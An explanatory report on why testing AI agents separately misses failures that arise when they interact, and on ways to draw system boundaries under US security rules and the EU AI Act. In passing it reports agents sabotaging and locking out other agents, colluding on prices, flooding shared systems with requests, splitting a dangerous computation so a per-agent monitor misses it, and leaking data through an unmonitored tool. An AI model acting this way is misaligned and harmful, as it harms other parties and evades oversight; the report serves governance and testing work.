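A fair objection is that the receiver contained the dangerous program all along, and that a tester who sent it enough numbers would have found it. The proof also does not show how often real components behave like this. Franco and Gershenson have another construction that avoids the objection. One agent does half of a computation and passes the result to another agent, which completes it. Neither half is dangerous, so a monitor that watches only one agent would let that agent's half through, even if it could recognise the complete program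 perfectly.

A 2024 experiment found a similar gap with real models. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt combined Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, language models from different developers. The pair produced vulnerable code in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when the models worked separately. Nugteren says the failure emerged solely from interaction, which is misleading because a person arranged the combination. The original paper's title is *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. The result shows the limits of testing models separately, but it is not evidence that models form harmful combinations by themselves. Both models are also now several generations old.

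Investigators can also easily blame interaction for a failure that would have happened anyway. *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes four cases. In the first, the failure would be much the same without the interaction. In the second, the interaction makes it more likely or more harmful. In the third, the failure appears only when components or steps combine. In the fourth, it concerns something that exists only between agents, such as collusion. An investigator can often tell the first three apart by removing the connection and running the system again to see whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. By this test, the double penalty is a failure of the third kind. The test does not work for collusion, because removing the connection removes the thing under study.

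Testing combinations directly soon requires many runs. Twenty components have 190 possible pairings if any component can connect to any other and direction doesn't matter. If one of the twenty is an orchestrator and the others communicate only through it, there are 19 links, but the orchestrator can still carry an error from any component to any other. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one run in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, or about 570,000 runs for all 190 pairings. The tester could still miss the double penalty, which takes three components, and twenty components have 1,140 possible groups of three.

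### Errors passed on

If a task takes ten steps and each is 99% reliable, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If each step is 95% reliable, it succeeds about 60% of the time. For the whole task to be 99% reliable, each step must be about 99.9% reliable.

These figures assume that every step must succeed, that the steps fail independently and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. If all ten steps fail on the same 1% of difficult cases, the system still succeeds 99% of the time. Repair also raises the success rate. For example, a purchasing manager who received an order for ten times the usual quantity would probably question it.

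Agents seem to correct fewer of each other's errors than one might hope. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a system in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues sets out six ways in which agents can fail together even when one organisation governs them all. In one of these, "cascading reliability failures", errors pass from one agent to the next. The report gives the example of an invented manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent reorganises the factory and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and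 warehouses. These three agents do their jobs correctly on the figures they receive, so each would pass its own test. The reliability arithmetic counts this as one failure, but its cost grows at every step.

An error can also arise between two agents that are both right. In another invented example, an agent managing a power network reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and the substation fails again. Reid and colleagues call this an inter-agent communication failure, and such failures appear to be common. Their 2026 report cites a study by Cemri and colleagues in which miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems.

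In the best-known real case of a spreading error, four agents spent four days in 2025 trying to recover a contact list that had never existed. They belonged to the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies ran for two hours a day, each with its own computer, and shared files and a group chat. Their task was to organise an event in San Francisco. *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, AI Village's own account, describes how OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents then searched for the contacts, although several people repeatedly told them there was no list. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the helpdesk.

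Accounts differ on how the error spread. Reid and colleagues emphasise the shared file system, which they say carried the error between agents without any message. But the organisers say o3 did send Sonnet a message. *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a page from AI Digest, which runs the Village, reproduces an organiser's message to the agents about sign-ups they wrongly thought they had lost. The organiser suspected that one agent had made up the sign-ups and that all the agents had then recorded the error in their memories. Messages, files and stored memories probably all contributed.

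A test of o3 alone could have revealed that it tends to invent facts, which AI Village found it did more than the others. Creating an empty file is a small mistake for an agent working alone, but in a shared folder the file looked like evidence for the invented fact, and four agents each lost about eight hours to one agent's mistake. In Yang and colleagues' terms, interaction amplified an existing fault.

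### Shared blind spots

The usual remedy for errors is to add checkers. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of errors get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose a fifth of each checker's misses come from one cause that affects all three at once, such as a misconception that all three models learned from the same training data. That shared cause lets 2% of errors past all three, and the remaining misses add only about 0.05 percentage points. The total is about twenty times the rate for independent checkers, and adding a fourth checker affected by the same cause would hardly reduce it.

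Three checkers that each miss 10% of errors could together miss anywhere from none to 10%, depending on how much their misses overlap. The overlap isn't a property of any one checker, so testing each one separately won't measure it.

The "fifth" is only an illustration, but there is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement could be luck, since two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Even so, an organisation that treats agreement between two models as confirmation is probably too confident.

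*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of a software project exactly the same name. The agents ran on the same model and started at the same time. The branch name matters little, but similar agents may also take the same risk or overlook the same fraud. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different histories and developers. The contact-list case, in which the four agents came from three companies, suggests that variety is a limited safeguard.

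Reid and colleagues call shared weaknesses of this kind monoculture collapse. They distinguish it from conformity bias, in which agents start with different answers and persuade one another to accept a wrong one. Shared weaknesses exist before the agents interact, so an organisation can look for them by testing every checker on the same errors, but it has to let the agents interact to find conformity bias.

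Anthropic compared what a model can do alone with what a group can do with the same information. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents held favoured the worse option, while facts that individual agents held privately showed that the other was better. When one agent had all the facts, it chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

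Making agents more sceptical would not solve this. In a separate experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which gave false information at a set rate. Newer models were better at discounting the false reports, and a more sceptical agent would presumably do better still. But in the group decisions, the agents had to take a lone dissenter seriously. Anthropic concludes that only adjusting how trusting agents are would fix one problem and worsen the other.

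Combining components can also make a system safer than its parts. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an imperfect AI checker can still reduce risk in a laboratory if it makes different mistakes from the people who work there. For example, a technician who misses 10% of hazards and an AI system that misses 30% will together miss only 3% if their misses are independent. A benchmark that fails the AI system for missing 30% would reject a useful safeguard. The argument depends on the technician staying as careful as before. If the technician relaxes because the AI system is also checking, the technician's miss rate will rise above 10%, and testing the two separately won't reveal the increase.

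### Conflicting aims

An organisation can create a conflict by giving each agent a sensible target. Reid and colleagues give another invented example, in which a retailer has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the cash tied up in unsold goods. When the stock agent increases its orders, the cash agent delays them, so the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires the finance director's approval for anything above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and swings between shortages and surpluses, but both agents meet their targets and would pass a test that scored each one separately. Reid and colleagues call this mixed motive dynamics.

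Agents can undermine each other even when their aims are compatible. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecast of a 300% rise in demand for retro games consoles. One agent orders more consoles, assuming prices will stay the same, while another raises the price by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the stock arrives. Reid and colleagues attribute this to a "deficient theory of mind", meaning that neither agent considers what the other knows or will do.

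Anthropic tested agents with conflicting aims after seeing similar behaviour in real deployments. It asked three copies of the same model to convert one program into three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. With every model, the agents began to sabotage one another's work, and in many runs one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The truce rate overstates how well Mythos 5 behaved, since Mythos-class models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

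Each of the three instructions was reasonable by itself. Two teams in the same company could easily create such a conflict by assigning overlapping work to their agents, and neither team's tests would include the other's instructions.

Agents whose interests coincide can harm other people. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. Even without a private channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. There is some real-world evidence from simpler software. A study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that German petrol stations' margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Because collusion happens between sellers, a test of a single pricing agent can show at most that the agent would go along with it.

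### Feedback loops and shared infrastructure

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Nugteren, who relies on the US regulators' report, writes that one sell order set off mutually reinforcing reactions among trading algorithms and temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. No individual system malfunctioned. The algorithms were not language-model agents, and Reid and colleagues treat algorithmic trading as only one contributor to the crash.

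A simplified calculation shows how component tests can miss such a loop. Suppose ten trading programs each respond to any sale by selling 9% as much. Every $100 of sales then triggers another $90, which triggers another $81, and so on, for a total of $1,000. An eleventh identical program raises the combined response to 99% and the total to $10,000. The new program would get the same test results as the others, but adding it makes total sales ten times larger. The calculation assumes that the programs keep responding in the same proportion and that no buyers step in, so it is not a model of the 2010 crash.

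The test environment can also hide feedback loops. A firm that tests a trading program on recorded prices won't see one, because recorded prices don't move when the program sells.

Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin also developed two hypothetical scenarios in which AI agents cause problems of this kind. In the smart-grid scenario, agents that trade electricity behave like a herd and make prices volatile. They may also collude tacitly, develop their own ways of communicating or, if they are of different kinds, make the market chaotic. The social-welfare scenario concerns implicit social scoring, which the researchers connect with social norms that emerge among the agents. Such scenarios are useful for deciding what to monitor, but they don't indicate how likely the problems are.

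Damage to shared infrastructure is easier to demonstrate. In one Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. To get their own jobs accepted, they set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second, which is a good tactic when only one agent is using the system. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

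Reid and colleagues describe a more mundane version that any company could face. An organisation gives a team of agents a fixed daily allowance for a paid online service. No agent has a reason to hold back, so they use up the allowance early, and even those that made few requests have to stop work. Waiting until the next day restores the allowance, but it would not restore a shared physical resource such as the water in a reservoir. Reid and colleagues also cite a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery. In most rounds the models exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

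### When one owner can test for these failures

A software engineer might reply that most of these failures are ordinary design faults, and that explaining them requires no new theory of emergence. The manufacturer needed a check for implausible quantities, the two agents in the power cut needed an agreed definition of "stable", and the job queue needed a limit on requests.

The reply is largely right when one organisation controls all the components. Franco and Gershenson point out that a group of agents, taken as a whole, is just a "bigger" agent. If every agent has limited memory and can handle only a limited range of values, the organisation can in principle determine whether the group is safe. However, the number of situations to check multiplies with every agent. If each agent can be in 1,000 states, three agents together can be in a billion. The organisation therefore has to test a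 sample of situations, as it would with any complicated software.

Reid and colleagues recommend putting all the agents in a controlled environment, configured as they will be in use, and letting them interact over many rounds. Testers should start with few agents and a narrow range of actions, and should deliberately introduce faults, for example by corrupting one agent's output or making another unavailable. The software company with fifty sub-agents can do all of this. The tests in the following table are based on these recommendations and on how each failure arises.

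| Failure | A test that could expose it | Whether one owner can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors passed on | Insert a known error early and see whether a later step catches it | Yes, if it can run every step |
| Misunderstood messages | Compare what the sender reported with what the receiver did | Yes, if it can see both sides of the exchange |
| Shared blind spots | Give all the checkers the same errors and count those that every checker misses | Yes, even with rented models, because it needs only their outputs |
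| Conformity | Record each agent's answer before and after discussion | Yes, if it runs the discussion |
| Conflicting aims | Run the agents together and score the organisation's overall result | Yes, if it sets all the aims |
| Feedback loops | Use a simulated environment that responds to what the agents do | Only partly, if other owners' agents also respond |
| Overused infrastructure | Run all the agents at full load at the same time | Yes for its own infrastructure, but not for a public service |

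An owner can sometimes test how components interact with little control over them. To look for the double penalty, the employer could submit four versions of the same application to its hiring platform, one with neither a career gap nor slow speech, one with only the gap, one with only the slow speech, and one with both. If recruiters usually reject the version with both and accept the rest, the combination is the problem. The employer would need many sets of applications, because a language model can write different notes from the same input and recruiters vary too. It would also need the suppliers' permission to submit invented applicants. It would not need to know how the screener or the video module works, but it would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier changed either of them.

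Testing is difficult even for an owner with full control. Reid and colleagues warn that testers usually simplify the system they simulate, so the simulated system may behave considerably differently from the real one in use. Agents also adapt to one another over time, and the same starting point can lead to different results, so testers need repeated runs, which are expensive. Owners also have little published work to guide them. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works on evaluation and benchmarks and concluded that isolating the effects of interaction remains an open problem.

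The engineer's reply is much weaker when different organisations own the agents. No trading firm could have reproduced the Flash Crash in its own laboratory, because it did not have its competitors' algorithms. Reid and colleagues see two options. The owners can agree to test their agents together in a shared environment, or an organisation can invent plausible versions of the other agents and test its own agent against them. The usefulness of the second option depends on how closely the invented agents resemble the real ones. A hotel could test its booking agent against a hundred imitations of guests' agents and still learn little about the agents that real guests send.

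## Drawing the boundary by control, by capability or by who can answer for the output

To test components together, a team has to decide which ones to include. The employer has to work out which of the hiring platform's four tools it should test, document or defend, even though all four are part of the platform in the everyday sense. US federal security officials draw the boundary around what an organisation manages. *The Two Boundaries* compares what a system can do with what its rules cover, while Hydari and Muzaffar start from who has to answer for the output. These approaches give three different boundaries for the hiring platform, and all three exclude the applicant.

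### What an official can authorise

Before a US federal agency puts an information system into use, a senior official must accept the remaining security risk. The authorization boundary determines what the official is accepting responsibility for. The *information system boundary* entry in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines it as all the components the official is to authorize, excluding connected systems that have their own authorization.

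A boundary drawn by control includes what the organisation can undertake to protect. Agencies set this boundary at the start of the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process for managing security and privacy risk. Staff collect design documents, network diagrams and organisation charts, then group elements under the same direct management, meaning that one body has authority over their budget, programme or operation. Elements include people and procedures as well as software. It also helps if they serve the same mission or handle similar information. Once the official responsible for accepting the risk has settled the boundary, staff choose safeguards for what is inside it and assessors check them. The main document is a security plan that describes the system and its safeguards, and the official relies on it when deciding whether to accept the risk.

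An agency has to authorise many small systems separately if it draws boundaries too narrowly, but a boundary that takes in too much makes the risk hard to manage. Splitting a system can also create a weakness, because an agency that assesses each segment of its internal network on its own may give one segment protections that are too weak for the others connected to it.

The agency doesn't have to run every safeguard itself. If several systems share a guarded building, the building's managers look after the locks and guards, and each system's security plan records that it inherits those controls. Systems can inherit controls from a shared login service in the same way. This avoids duplicated effort, but a fault in an inherited control affects every system that relies on it.

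Outside suppliers that process federal information have to meet the same security requirements as the agency, but they are harder to handle because the agency may have little say over how they do so. The agency may base its confidence on evidence from the supplier or an independent assessor, or on past experience. If that isn't enough, it can add its own safeguards, accept more risk, find another supplier or do without the service. *Rev5 Control Guidance*, from FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services, treats access to and from external systems separately from the agreement that owners make when they exchange data. That agreement would typically also record the external owner's duties.

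Officials from several organisations can jointly authorise a system of systems, but as with any collaborative arrangement, the authorisation lasts only while they all agree.

The method fails when the harm isn't a security failure. The employer could authorise its interview-notes assistant, list the screener and the video module as external services, and obtain excellent evidence that neither leaks data. The scores would reach the assistant intact and only authorised people would see them, but the rejected applicant's illness would still count against her twice.

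### FedRAMP's narrower scope

FedRAMP's earlier draft guidance described a boundary that included all technologies, internal and external services, and other systems that a cloud service relied on. Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards* reported that the programme wanted to replace this approach with "a simple and reasonable test".

The test is now in force for some providers. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include a resource if it is likely to handle federal customer data or likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A third party's resource that meets the test is also in scope, and the provider has to document how it uses and configures the resource, why it needs it, and how it reduces the potential impact on the data. The older guidance covered outside services too, so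 the main change is that providers can leave out components that don't affect the data's security.

These rules have applied since 4 July 2026 to new certifications under 20x, the programme's newer route. They become compulsory under the older route, Rev5, on 1 January 2027, but each provider has a grace period until its first independent assessment after that date. FedRAMP has also started listing the third-party resources within each service's scope on its public marketplace, separating certified from uncertified ones. Customers can now see some of their supplier's suppliers, which would have helped the employer whose notes changed when a developer updated the model.

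If a federal agency bought the hiring platform, its applicants' details would presumably count as federal customer data. The software vendor would then have to include the screener, the video module and the feedback dashboard in its assessment, since all three handle that data. The assistant built by the agency's own staff would not be part of the vendor's service, and the agency would have to authorise it separately. The vendor's assessment would cover the dashboard, which had no part in the rejection, but not the assistant, where the two penalties combine.

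NIST is adapting its security controls to AI through a planned series of "overlays", which are selections from its general catalogue of controls, adjusted for particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases, including the two that matter most here, single-agent and multi-agent systems. When NIST last updated the page, on 20 October 2026, it listed no public draft for either. (NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) In a January outline, NIST (2026) scheduled the agent volume last and aimed to finish the series in 2027, if resources allowed. NIST says organisations will not have to use the overlays.

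The hiring platform would need more than one overlay. Automated CV screening is one of two examples in the January outline, which covers predictive AI, while the assistant would come under generative AI or agents. NIST says organisations can combine overlays, but the outline addresses the risks of each type of AI and includes little about what happens when one type feeds another. The multi-agent overlay may not cover every arrangement either, because NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes multi-agent systems as agents that cooperate. That description fits the software company's fifty sub-agents but not a traveller's agent negotiating with a hotel's.

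Existing practice is still a reasonable starting point. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among commenters on agent security that established principles remain relevant but need adapting.

### What the system can do and what the rules cover

*The Two Boundaries* classifies effects, which are actions such as sending an email, changing a database or calling another program. If the system can produce an effect, the paper calls it governed capability when a rule covers it and ungoverned capability when none does. Incidents come from ungoverned capability. Rules about effects that the system cannot produce are "governance theater". The paper accepts that such rules can signal an organisation's values or prepare for a planned feature, but they can also make coverage look better than it is.

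One of the paper's examples is an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information but does not monitor the browsing tool. The agent retrieves sensitive data, puts it into a web address and opens the address with the browsing tool, so the data leaves by an ungoverned route. The filter also searches email subject lines for credit card numbers, but the agent has no access to any, so this check gives only the appearance of protection.

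The paper does not set out a procedure, but the comparison suggests one. Engineers list what each component can do, based on its tools, credentials and connections, and whoever is responsible for policy lists what each rule and check covers. They then match the two lists to make an inventory that pairs each capability with the rule that governs it. If a capability has no matching rule, they write one or remove the capability. If a rule has no matching capability, they delete the rule or mark it as intended for later.

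Suppose the employer gives its interview-notes assistant an email tool so that it can ask candidates for missing dates. Until then, the assistant could only read results and write drafts, and the employer's rules required that each draft match its sources and that a recruiter read it. With the new tool, the assistant could ask a candidate to explain an eighteen-month gap, receive an answer about an illness and put that in the note. It could also send one candidate's video score to another candidate. The recruiter reads every note but none of the emails. Connecting the tool moved the boundary of what the assistant can do, but not the boundary of what the rules cover. If the employer writes a rule about emails and later removes the tool, the rule will cover something the assistant can no longer do.

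A new tool adds more than one capability because an agent can combine it with its other tools. An agent with three tools can make 243 different sequences of five calls (3⁵), and an agent with four can make 1,024 (4⁵), without counting differences in what each call contains. This makes it impractical to write a rule for every sequence.

*The Two Boundaries* therefore proposes a different architecture, in which AI components would only compute and issue structured requests, for example to send an email. A single gate would check whether the component had permission, then carry out or refuse the request. If nothing could act except through the gate, every effect would be subject to some rule and the two boundaries would coincide.

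The paper argues that checking an agent's behaviour cannot provide the same guarantee. It relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. So no checker can determine in advance, for every agent, whether it will ever break a policy. But a guard that inspects each email before it leaves doesn't have to predict the agent's behaviour, and the paper's own gate works in much the same way. The paper's useful advice, to leave no route around the gate, does not depend on the theorem.

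The paper calculates that if monitoring covers 99% of the ways a system can act, the chance of at least one unmonitored action in 100 is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This assumes that each action is an independent random choice among all the possible ways. An assistant that writes drafts all day may never use an unmonitored one, whereas an attacker would look for one immediately.

The gate is a good defence against misuse of the email tool if someone writes suitable permissions. It would not help the rejected applicant, because the assistant had permission to read both results and write a note, so its requests would pass. *The Two Boundaries* acknowledges that a system can enforce a bad policy perfectly, and that most existing agent software would need rebuilding to work this way. Somebody also has to decide whose capabilities to list before using the method.

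### Tools and agents that arrive at run time

Any list of components is provisional if an agent can find and connect to new tools while it works. Under the Risk Management Framework, a new service or a change in how a system processes information can lead the authorising official to reauthorise the system. Officials can do this for a software update every few months, but not between an agent's tool calls.

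The organisation can instead define the boundary by a condition of entry, such as approval. Suppose an orchestrator can choose from a catalogue of thirty approved agents and uses four of them on a particular run. All thirty belong inside the boundary, because any of them could take part in the next run, but the record of this run should show which four were used. Somebody then has to approve the addition of a thirty-first agent. Whoever does so should also state whether the new agent may call others, because otherwise it could bring in agents that nobody has approved. This wider boundary takes more work to test, since thirty agents can combine in far more ways than four.

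An orchestrator that can use any agent it finds online has no such catalogue. Common protocols make it easier to connect to strangers' tools, but the organisation can't tell from them which tools will be used. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that a protocol can specify how to describe and call a tool while leaving the orchestrator to select it. The organisation could block outgoing calls to agents that nobody has approved, but it would lose much of the flexibility that made the orchestrator attractive. Otherwise it has to accept that it cannot list the parts of its system in advance, and limit what any unknown agent can receive or do.

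### Who has to stand behind the output

Hydari and Muzaffar start with an output that someone will act on and ask who must be able to defend it. Two factors determine where the accountability boundary falls. Verification cost is what it takes to find out whether an output is correct, complete and defensible enough to use. Responsibility transferability is how far the duty to stand behind the output can move to another organisation, for instance through a warranty or insurance. A task can rate well on one factor and badly on the other. For example, a lawyer may be able to check the citations in a brief easily but remains responsible for filing it.

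If outputs are easy to check and responsibility for them can be transferred, the theory predicts a "component" strategy, in which a customer calls an outside service and uses the result. Extracting fields from standard documents is the clearest example, because anyone can compare the fields with the original. Certification or insurance can also make this strategy possible for outputs that customers would struggle to check themselves.

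If either condition fails, the theory predicts an "integrated" strategy. Outside software may still do some of the computing, but whoever must defend the output keeps control of the evidence, review and sign-off. The main example is audit, where a conclusion without a trail of evidence has no standing. A "dual-track" strategy combines the two. For example, a company might buy a risk score for a supplier as a component, while named people inside the company decide whether to approve the supplier.

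An organisation draws a boundary this way by listing the outputs that people act on, estimating how hard each is to check, and establishing who would have to defend it. That party then needs control of the evidence and the final decision. The result is a register showing who signs off each output, on what evidence and under which rules. Hydari and Muzaffar would include instructions to agents among those rules and check the instructions against formal policy.

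Without such a register, an organisation may treat a decision it has to defend as if it were a component. The theory predicts that rule debt will then build up faster and the customer will bear it. If the employer hands first-round rejections to a general-purpose agent and tells it in a prompt to be wary of long career gaps, the agent's developer won't know the rule exists, but the employer will still have to answer for every resulting rejection.

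Boundaries drawn by this method can move even when the components stay the same. Better checking tools or accepted certification make outsourcing easier, while a public failure may show that checking was harder than customers thought. Hydari and Muzaffar expect customers to outsource work before they outsource responsibility for it. They also expect that, after a failure, customers will demand back control of evidence and sign-off before they stop using the outside service.

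Hydari and Muzaffar have not tested their theory's seven propositions, and they chose their six illustrations for contrast. They suggest measuring verification cost by the time an expert needs to check an output, transferability by indemnity clauses and liability caps, and rule debt by the number of agents' decisions that lack a policy owner or test record. Researchers could then compare many tasks, or follow the same tasks before and after a new regulation or liability ruling. The central claim would be wrong if companies outsourced audit sign-off as readily as document extraction once orchestrators made both easy to call.

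The June 2026 ruling against Workday might offer one such comparison, because it made vendors directly liable for some conduct under California law. Researchers could check whether vendors took more control of evidence and review for Californian employers than for others. The theory mostly treats responsibility as staying with one party or moving to another, but the ruling shows that a vendor can become responsible while the employer remains responsible too.

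In these tests, researchers would need to judge transferability and boundary strategy from different evidence, because judgments based on the same contracts would be bound to agree. Even a successful test would show only where companies tend to keep control, which may not be where the people affected would want it.

### Who gets left outside

The American philosopher C. West Churchman, a pioneer of systems thinking, was writing about the choice of boundaries by the 1960s. For anything near a system's edge, he proposed asking whether the decision-maker can do anything about it and whether it matters to the objectives. Something that matters but the decision-maker cannot change belongs to the system's environment. By this test, the video module's scoring method would be in the employer's environment. But the answers depend on who counts as the decision-maker and whose objectives matter, which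 cannot be determined from a diagram of the components.

Werner Ulrich, who studied with Churchman, developed the idea into what is now called boundary critique. In the 1980s he set out twelve questions about whose interests a plan serves, who controls it, whose knowledge counts, and who speaks for those it affects but does not involve. People answer each question twice, for how things are and for how they ought to be, and then argue about the differences. Ulrich argued that experts have no special authority over these judgements. Knowing how the screener works doesn't make an engineer the right person to decide whether an applicant's lost opportunity counts as a harm caused by the system.

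On the hiring platform, the employer and its suppliers control the tools and hold the knowledge that counts, and nobody speaks for applicants. If a disability organisation helped draw the boundary, the boundary might also include a way to request an alternative to the video interview, and the people who saw that a video was compulsory and never applied. Neither appears in any list of components, and the people who never applied are also missing from the employer's data.

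The feedback dashboard would probably fall inside the boundary again too. Leaving it out made sense when the aim was to explain the rejection, because it had no part in that decision. But it is the only one of the four tools that carries anything candidates say about the process, so it matters a great deal if the aim is to give applicants some influence over how the platform treats them. For that purpose, a summary of overall experience looks inadequate.

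Boundary critique has no natural stopping point, because there is always someone else a decision might affect. An employer can also hold the discussion and then ignore it. Someone still has to draw a boundary before anyone can test what is inside it, but the method can make that person record who is outside and why.

### Three boundaries for one hiring platform

The table below applies the first three methods from the employer's point of view. The entries are inferences, because no source discusses this platform in these terms.

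| Component or person | By control | By capability | By answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | Outside, as an external service | Inside, because it scores and can exclude applicants | Results inside; scoring method uncertain |
| Video-interview module | Outside, as an external service | Inside, because it scores and can exclude applicants | Results inside; scoring method uncertain |
| Interview-notes assistant | Inside | Inside | Inside, with its instructions |
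| Recruiter | Inside | Outside, because only the software's effects count | Inside, as the person who decides |
| Feedback dashboard | Outside, as an external service | Inside, though its only effect is a summary | Outside |
| Applicant | Outside | Outside | Outside, as someone to whom the employer may owe an explanation |

The uncertain entries matter most. Hydari and Muzaffar treat a supplier-risk score as a component because a customer can compare its inputs with its outputs. By analogy, the employer could buy CV scores as components and keep only the rejection decision inside the boundary. But nobody can easily tell whether a CV score is right, and a simple check of one score would not reveal a penalty that arises from two scores together. If verification is that hard, the theory points towards integration, and the employer needs enough evidence about the scoring to defend how it uses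 the result. Whether the screener belongs inside the boundary therefore depends on an estimate of how hard the scores are to verify, and sensible people could disagree about that estimate.

Of the three, answerability gives the employer the best chance of finding the double penalty. Someone who had to justify this rejection would ask for the note and both scores, and would see that the two small penalties had a common cause. An official checking security would have no reason to look at them together. An engineer listing capabilities might, but only if the list included "combines two scores in one judgement", which lists of tool calls usually don't.

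The other two methods are more useful once the employer has chosen the decision it must defend. It can work backwards from the rejection to everything that could influence it, including tools the assistant might add later, and then mark which of those it can change itself. That would put the screener and the video module inside the boundary for testing, even though the employer manages neither. It would also show the employer where it needs a supplier's agreement to fix problems found in testing.

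## Drawing the boundary by purpose: the EU AI Act

The AI Act also starts from the decision that a system helps to make, but it gives most weight to the provider's intended use, and the resulting classification determines the legal duties. An employer in the EU cannot choose which of its hiring tools count as high-risk under the Act, although it can draw any boundary it likes for its own tests.

### From intended purpose to legal duties

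Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as forecasts, text or decisions, that can affect the physical or digital world. The system may adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to. The requirement to infer excludes some software. The feedback dashboard is probably not an AI system if it only averages star ratings with a fixed formula, but it is one if it uses a language model to summarise candidates' comments.

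The Act has no separate category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents meet every element of Article 3(1). They add that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates the model and the system separately, and different companies may have duties for each. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its architecture.

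The second step is to establish the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as, in effect, a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and notes that many providers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment in their marketing.

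Article 6 then sets the risk class. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment. It is also normally high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. The employment entry covers recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

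Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions but does not replace or influence them without proper human review, or prepares for an assessment without making one. The provider decides whether a system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can overrule its decision. A system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate characteristics such as a person's health, reliability or performance at work.

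Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's risk class, because it does not change the system's purpose. Workday's argument that its customers make the hiring decisions would therefore do little to keep a screening tool out of the high-risk class, even if that argument succeeded in a California court.

The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. It must manage risks, document the system, design it so that people can oversee it, make it accurate and robust, assess its conformity with the Act before launch and monitor it afterwards. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment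 until 15 January 2027. Among employers, the duty mainly affects public bodies and companies that provide public services. A public hospital using the hiring platform would therefore have to do the assessment, but a private retailer normally would not.

### Components that share a purpose

A vendor could try to avoid these duties by splitting a ranking tool into separate modules that extract skills, compare them with the job and sort the results, and claiming an exemption for each. To prevent this, the European Commission proposes to assess several AI systems as one when they form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". A module that is exempt on its own would lose its exemption if the whole configuration influences key aspects of a high-risk decision.

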